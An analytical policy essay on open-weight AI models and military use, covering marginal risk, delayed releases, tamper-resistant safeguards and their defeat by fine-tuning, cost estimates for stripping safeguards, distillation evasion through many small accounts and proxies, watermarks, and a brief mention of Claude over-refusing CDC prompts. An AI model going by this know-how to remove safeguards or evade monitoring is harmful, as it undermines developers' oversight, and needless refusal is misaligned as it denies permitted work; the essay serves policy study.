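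Cybersecurity is a middle case between weapons and office work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai was trying to build a better programming agent and also rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model's ability to exploit those flaws grew faster than the company had expected. A release threshold for hacking ability can therefore also hold back a model that businesses want for ordinary programming. Developers still find it easier to set a threshold for hacking than for planning, because a working attack on Chrome is more plainly dangerous in the wrong hands than a well-organised supply route.

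An open-weight model that improved military planning would help Ukraine as well as Russia. A developer that treated all military competence as a harm would be taking a position on war that most governments reject. A developer also could not use a capability threshold for release to favour particular armies, because published weights are available to all of them.

### The marginal-risk argument

Many developers avoid the problem of an absolute threshold by asking how much risk a release would add. This marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it does not. If an equally good model is already available, publishing another one adds very little risk. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Meta did too in its reply about ChatBIT.

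The argument is strong for the Chinese military, which already has several capable Chinese models to choose from. If an American company withheld a model of similar quality, a PLA unit summarising foreign news would lose little. Substitutes also matter in cyberattacks. According to an analysis in Lawfare, attackers cannot yet rely on an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but experts already work faster with one.

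But another model counts as a substitute only if a military can use it for the same purpose. OpenAI was partly reassured that retrained gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, its closed model. A military unit that needs its own copy of the weights can't use o3, so the only relevant comparison for that unit is with other open-weight models.

Test scores can also miss what makes a release valuable. OpenAI studied the larger gpt-oss model because it was more capable, but the smaller one runs on a laptop, which may matter more to soldiers in the field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models might differ in ways they did not measure, such as how easy each model is to run or fine-tune.

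The most serious objection is that small steps add up. By Z.ai's figures, the best ExploitBench score among the open-weight models in the table rose from 24.4% to 32.2% and then to 54.4% in about three months. A rule that no release may beat the best existing open-weight model by more than ten points would have allowed Kimi K3 and blocked GLM-5.3. But Z.ai could have followed the rule and still released the same model by publishing it as the last of three versions, each seven or eight points better than the one before.

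Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a high or critical level without any single release making a clear difference. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, but did not propose a numerical threshold at which releases should stop.

The argument is also partly circular. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and neither has published. The first to publish causes nearly all of the added harm, and the second can then truthfully say that its own release adds little. Each therefore has a reason to let the other publish first. But if each expects the other to publish anyway, neither has much reason to hold back.

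Competition between countries further limits what a developer can control. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall presents the popularity of Chinese models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers have limits. An American company can withhold its own weights, but it can't stop Moonshot, a Chinese developer, from releasing its weights. The American company can still affect how soon an ability becomes public, and in cybersecurity a few months can be enough to fix many flaws.

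### The case for openness

Developers deciding whether to release weights also have to consider the benefits. UK AISI lists privacy and control, which also attract armies, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Another benefit is lower cost. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models it tested alongside them. Lower prices help attackers, but they also help a hospital that wants to check its own network.

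Cybersecurity defenders already use open-weight models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help. While announcing a new model, Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Openness makes outside checks easier too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without depending on Z.ai's cooperation.

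AI companies disagree, and they tend to favour the policy that suits their business. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, told Axios that excellent open models "should be used". Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A commentary from CNAS (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

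### Between publishing and withholding

A developer that is unsure about a model can delay releasing its weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in a controlled environment and worked on the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

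The two-week delay was more useful as a head start for defenders, though a short one. Anthropic gave defenders longer with Mythos Preview, which it supplied only to selected organisations from April 2026. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and had had access for more than four months when GLM-5.3 became public.

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against limiting strong models to a very small number of partners, because attackers will not wait. It would rather equip trusted defenders quickly. A company can do this while keeping the weights private, since it can give thousands of defenders access through a service and still close suspicious accounts.

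Delaying a model's release does much less to limit military uses other than cyberattacks. Defenders can use the delay to patch a flaw in Chrome before attackers get the model. But a country has no comparable defense against an enemy whose staff uses the model to read reports faster, so the delay only postpones the enemy's benefit.

Developers can also publish a smaller model and withhold the larger one. Z.ai released the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence while holding back the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. At 4 bits per parameter, Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but manageable for a headquarters with a few large graphics processors. Publishing only the smaller model can prevent the release of the most advanced hacking skills, but it does little to limit translation or summarising, which smaller models already do well enough. An army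 may also prefer a model that needs less hardware.

A developer that withholds its weights can still refuse a military customer, as OpenAI did when Unit 8200 asked for an offline model, but it gives up the users and outside improvements that open models attract. The refusal matters to an army that wants to run a model independently only until another developer publishes one that is good enough. Several developers have already published models good enough for most intelligence and office work.

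## Making weights resist fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models can try to build in safeguards that survive further training by others, a property researchers call tamper resistance. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. This works fairly well for narrow subjects such as the biology of dangerous viruses, at least against people who lack their own data on the subject. It does very little to stop an army from using a model for help with reports and plans, because the abilities this requires come from nearly all of the training data.

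### Why trained refusals are shallow

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of its training. By then the model has processed trillions of tokens, including plenty of chemistry, biology and military history. Refusal training uses examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals to adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely answer, but it does not delete the underlying knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that removing a capability that a base model already has is extremely hard.

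Safety training also acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Once an answer begins with "I'm sorry", a refusal follows almost automatically, so the training changes little after that point. Because the change is so narrow, a little further training is enough to undo it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method whose effect extends further into an answer than that of standard training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, it suppressed the unsafe wording 2.7 times as strongly. That should make a model harder to trick, but anyone who holds the weights can still retrain it.

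Refusals can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless fine-tuning made models answer harmful requests more often. The effect varies a lot. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, kept almost all of its refusals.

### Training against simulated tampering

One way to make a safeguard last is to simulate attacks on the model while training it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, treating biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking separately. For each subject, they first scrambled the model's internal processing of related text, then ran 750 training cycles. Each cycle simulated attackers retraining the model for 64 steps, measured how much of the knowledge came back, and adjusted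 the original weights so that the next attack would recover less.

In symbols, the training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the following sum, averaged over the simulated attacks:

*λ₁ L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ L₂(θ)*

*attack(θ)* is the weights after an attack. *L₁* is low when the attacked model is very unsure which token comes next in dangerous text. *L₂* is low when the original model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as before. The numbers *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the balance between *L₁* and *L₂*, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

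Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures the model's uncertainty, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If only four tokens were possible and the model gave each of them 25%, the entropy would be 1.39, the maximum. If it gave one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.17. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried rewarding wrong predictions instead of uncertain ones, but that worked less well because the attacked model's errors rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again.

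The researchers tested the result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but contain no recipes. The researchers ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the others, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival method after attack |
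|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, but the defended models scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on questions about other subjects. TAR was also less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

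### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model with the original software. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices the software makes during training. In the most successful run of each attack, the model scored more than 60%, close to its score without any defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported about 45% for one of these attacks and no recovery for the other two.

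Averaging results across fine-tuning attempts can make a defence look stronger than it is. In an invented example, four out of five attempts leave the model at 25% and the fifth raises it to 65%. The average of 33% makes the defence look successful, even though the attacker can keep the model that reached 65%.

Qi and colleagues got a similar result for a second defence, RepNoise. Its makers had reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on 10,000 examples.

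TAR had also damaged the model more than the first tests suggested. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 74.4% to less than 5%. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the unprotected model did. Few businesses would want such a model, so a developer would struggle to justify publishing it.

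According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims hundreds. They suggest that developers specify which kinds of attack and how much training a claim of resistance covers, much as a burglary rating specifies what a safe can withstand. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

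Broader tests in 2026 were no more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues put 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, through nine kinds of attack and searched for the most damaging version of each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Under its most damaging attack, every model scored at least 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR got only 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% without TAR. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion.

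Some defences did well when Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened the attack. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers, because the company can limit how much they train. An army that has the weights can train for as long as it likes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) re-tested six defences and found that their protection eroded as training continued.

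### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, aimed instead to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. All the models had the usual objective of predicting the next token, and only their training data differed.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

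The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP after removing those that were easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times what defences added after training had achieved. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects.

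These results are more convincing than TAR's because they have a simple explanation. An attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of recovering knowledge it already contains. But the models were small and fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard biology questions right, so the same filter might not protect a model as capable as DeepSeek's. Several large developers say they filter their data for dangerous content, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had explained exactly what it removed or how well this worked.

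### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Training a model on 300 million tokens is cheap. The calculation below estimates the number of operations with the usual approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens. It assumes an Nvidia H100 processor that performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Training | Operations | Time on one H100 | Cost |
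|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens, the *Deep Ignorance* attack | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 hours | $26 |
| 300 billion tokens, a defence 1,000 times as strong | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,700 hours | $26,000 |
| 550 billion tokens, training the model from scratch | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 hours | $48,000 |

The real attack was less efficient, taking about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at the same price. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

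A student could therefore afford the computing, but good data would be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of fairly harmless papers, and they cite an estimate that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Building a collection of dangerous material would require experts who know what to include and can tell whether the retrained model's answers are right. The engineering is becoming less of an obstacle, because other AI models can help with it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tamper resistance then becomes mostly a matter of raising the attacker's costs.

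A criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for the computing and the data. It would mainly struggle to recruit biologists without attracting police attention. Filtering would do less to stop a group that wanted help with hacking, since security researchers publish a lot about software flaws.

A state faces none of these obstacles. It has its own scientists and secret documents, and $200,000 is less than the average price in the PLA's published AI contract awards. With 1,000 processors, it could overcome even a defence 1,000 times as strong as the one in *Deep Ignorance* in less than nine hours.

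The cost is also small for the newest models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China estimated that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, would cost "a few thousand dollars in compute". This is plausible, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about 109 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so training it on 300 million tokens would cost about $2,850 if every parameter processed every token. Removing refusals usually takes far less training, though a model of this size needs many processors at once.

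Many users would not have to pay even this much. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete test, because people who run a model on their own machines can often get around its safeguards without changing the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

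### Newer methods that act during training

Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

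The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in its original training, not how much more work an attacker would need to teach it medicine afterwards. When Rathi and Radford tested resistance to such retraining, filtering held up about ten times as well as a leading method for making a trained model forget.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times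 in the largest. The suppressed model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, suffered only slightly more than it did under filtering alone.

A twentyfold gain is impressive for such a simple change, but it lengthens the attack on one H100 from less than two seconds to about half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi's figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* measured a model's answers to questions about biological threats.

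Another approach is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small set of parameters during training, then delete those parameters before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method for doing this. Restoring the knowledge took as many steps of retraining as it did after strict filtering of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach has the advantage of producing two models from one training run. A developer could publish the reduced model and give the complete one to trusted laboratories.

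Some developers of biological models already leave viral data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. It is not yet clear how long this protection lasts. Other researchers have trained Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit.

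### Why it suits pathogens better than armies

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of the documents. The details of how a virus becomes more infectious meet both conditions, so a developer can remove them and still have a model that writes, translates and programs well. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of safety methods for censorship, notes that simple filters remove specific facts and events more easily than abstract ideas, which require more sophisticated tools.

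Most military work depends on abilities that no filter can isolate. To keep a model from planning a supply convoy, a developer would have to remove road maps, timetables and much of what people have written about logistics from its training data. Removing only openly military text would be easier, but it would also remove news, history and the laws of war. That could make an army's model more dangerous, because a model not trained on the Geneva Conventions would probably miss even more legal constraints than the models in *WARBENCH* did.

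A developer might instead want the model to keep its knowledge but refuse military work. Filtering the training data may not achieve this, because refusal is a tendency, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot reliably control tendencies, which do not depend on precise facts. For example, models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic.

The army also has its own training data, the lack of which is the biggest obstacle for a student trying to defeat a safeguard. If EdgeRunner's 1.6 million training records averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 800 million tokens, more than twice the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. An army could fill a gap in a model's military knowledge through ordinary fine-tuning, without setting out to defeat a safeguard.

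Retrieval can supply information that was filtered out of a model's training data, without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail this test, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly and the model adds little. That argument is reasonable for a would-be poisoner looking for one fact, but weaker for an intelligence service that already has the documents and wants a machine to read thousands of them quickly. Genie, the Israeli army's chatbot, works this way.

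Hacking is again a middle case, and a model can learn much of the skill after the base model is trained. Filtering the base model's data would not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains, which all came from later training.

Tamper resistance can offer little protection for the small vision models on drones. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a large share of the original training cost, because such attackers could train an unprotected model of their own. The cost of training a new model therefore limits what any defence can achieve. That cost is high for a leading language model, which few states could reproduce, but a small workshop with enough labelled images could afford to train a detector with 7 million parameters from scratch.

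## Monitoring use, detecting distillation and tracing released models

A developer may be unable to see how people use its model if a cloud company or a government hosts it, even if the weights are unpublished. Developers have used monitoring to catch Chinese companies copying American models on a large scale, but none has publicly reported using it to catch an army running a downloaded model.

### What a developer can see

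| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Account details, payments, prompts and answers | Block answers, limit use or close the account |
| A cloud partner's service | Usually sales figures and whatever the partner reports | Ask the partner to act, or end their contract |
| A gated download | The name and organisation an applicant gives, and the date of the download | Turn the applicant down |
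| A copy on an isolated network | Nothing | Complain or sue if it hears of the use some other way |

In a gated download, people have to identify themselves before they get the model's weights. Meta released Llama 1 this way, and the weights leaked within about a week. An army can also avoid identifying itself by applying through a university or a contractor. The developer learns only who the honest applicants are and can't see what they do with the model.

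A closed model can be just as hard for its developer to monitor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, has only a limited monitor. This monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

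Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov either, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. Anthropic supplied the evidence for this, but the government did not dispute it. Anthropic's limits on military use are therefore only promises in a contract, much like the terms of the Llama licence. However, Anthropic knows who its customer is and decides whether to supply the next version.

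### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with Israel's Unit 8200 is the clearest case of a host cutting off a military customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

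On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft published his message as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), the services included cloud storage and AI. Microsoft needed neither a court order nor the army's cooperation, but nobody could have disabled a Llama model on the unit's own servers in the same way.

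Microsoft opened the review because of the Guardian's story and acted 50 days after it was published, although the recordings were in Microsoft's own data centre. A cloud company can see how much a customer stores and spends, but it usually promises not to read the files, so it may not know whether they contain phone calls or payroll records.

The delay also gave the unit time to leave Microsoft's cloud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces parts of the Guardian's later reporting, says the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's decision may have disrupted the unit's work, but the unit probably kept its recordings.

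### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms before anyone accused it of breaking them. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

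The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. The company refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it must have learned of the operation another way, such as from the contractor or the press. Its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but the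 Pentagon still cited the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a war.

In August the district court struck down the designation made under the first law, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the second law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the test is a company's conduct and requires no hostile motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association.

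Anthropic argued that it has no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

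The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot change the copy that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how the next one will behave. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which should catch an obvious fault but may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

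The dispute supports Grogan's argument that open weights suit governments, because an army can retrain a downloaded model that refuses too often. The appeals ruling may discourage other American suppliers from setting limits. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

### Military researchers who copied closed models

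Distillation lets an army copy some of a closed model's abilities into a model it can run on a network the developer cannot see. On 1 August 2026, AsiaOne carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the technique. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and found about two dozen further cases with military links.

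In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same job inside military networks. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* quotes their finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

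Reuters says the unit used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code". Sending such code to OpenAI would have caused the leak the researchers wanted to avoid. The method makes more sense if they sent ordinary code to GPT-3.5 and kept the sensitive code for the finished Chinese model, but the public accounts do not establish whether they did. The accounts also differ on what kind of unit it was. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, whereas Cheung suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

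The paper shows that a military unit got useful training data from OpenAI, which could in principle see every request. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, so it is not known whether the company noticed. The paper does not show that the PLA can copy the best American models, because summarising code is a narrow task and GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025.

Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. The university has close links to the arms industry, but it is a civilian institution and the paper describes only a possible use, so this is weak evidence of military use. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and that it monitors for violations. The researchers must have got around the restriction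 on access, and there is no public sign that Anthropic's monitoring detected them.

In an earlier case, Cheung describes work by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary police force. The researchers asked OpenAI's InstructGPT for eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. This gave them better training data than the model alone could supply, and they made the corrections on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see them.

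Some of the 80 cases in the review involved shrinking vision models, and most of the distillation for public security that Cheung found appears to have used Chinese models, so the cases are not all examples of the PLA copying American models. Chinese journals often take one to two years to publish, so current projects may use much better teacher models than those in the papers.

### Chinese companies and the 24,000 accounts

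The largest known copying campaigns involved companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's account as summarised in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader whose scores could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model.

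In April 2026, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The Chinese government denies this, accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. In July, Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations.

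Moonshot's denial does not directly contradict Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic made the accusation in February, five months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and it was about queries to Claude rather than the training of one particular model. Anthropic competes with these companies and decided for itself which exchanges counted as distillation. Still, OpenAI and Google reported similar activity at about the same time, which makes the general pattern credible.

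How much the companies gained from distillation is less certain. Toner thinks it helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, since it mostly supplies training data and cannot reproduce a whole model. The companies' distillation could matter more to the PLA than its own. PLA procurement documents have named DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models, so the PLA could get some of Claude's abilities by downloading these models, without ever contacting Anthropic. Nobody has publicly traced a particular ability from Claude to the PLA through one of them.

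### Why a small dataset gets through

Developers look for distillation by checking accounts and analysing traffic. They compare a customer's stated identity with evidence such as payment details and location. They also look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers sending nearly identical prompts, or steady requests for worked reasoning on every subject in turn. These methods are good at finding very large campaigns. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

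Resellers make both methods less effective. Just Security describes a proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. A single account looks normal, so the developer has to work out which accounts belong to the same network.

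A military laboratory with a narrow task needs far less data. If it wanted 10,000 code summaries, it would need 15 accounts at 670 summaries each, and the project would be 1/1,600 the size of the campaigns that Anthropic reported. One person sending 100 requests a day could finish in about 100 working days. The prompts would also look harmless, because ordinary programmers ask for code summaries too, and the prompts need not reveal that the answers will train a model for the PLA.

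A more sensitive detector would flag too many honest customers. In a hypothetical service with a million customers, 100 are collecting data for military models. A detector that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 of the collectors and about 1,000 innocent customers. Staff could investigate all the flagged accounts, but closing them all would lose the service business. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would obstruct legitimate use in this way.

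Anthropic is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Some developers already show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Showing only a summary should hinder a company that wants to reproduce the reasoning, but not a laboratory that needs only a correct label or a short summary.

None of these defences applies when the teacher is an open-weight model. A PLA laboratory can run DeepSeek R1 on its own servers and collect as many answers as it likes. As open-weight models improve, the laboratory has less reason to use an American service whose provider might detect the distillation.

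### Watermarks

If a developer fails to detect distillation, it may still be able to recognise the resulting model by a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and the division changes with the preceding words. The software that picks each token slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

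In ordinary text, about half the tokens should be green, so a passage of 200 tokens would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 passages.

A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a weaker version of the watermark, which the developer can detect only with a lot of text from the suspect model. Suppose 51% of the student's tokens are green, when chance would give 50%. In 1,000 tokens that is an excess of 10, well within the standard deviation of about 16. In 100,000 tokens the excess is 1,000, more than six times the standard deviation of 158.

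Sander and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which Cheung cites. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect training on watermarked answers when only 5% of the training text carried the mark, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000. In their tests, nobody had tried to remove the mark. According to Cheung, researchers affiliated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University have written a paper on removing watermarks while keeping the abilities learned from the teacher.

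The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Outsiders cannot judge the claim without the tests or the names of the models.

Watermarks are less useful for tracing open-weight models because, in the usual designs, the watermark comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the weights. An army that has downloaded the model can run it with software that doesn't add the watermark.

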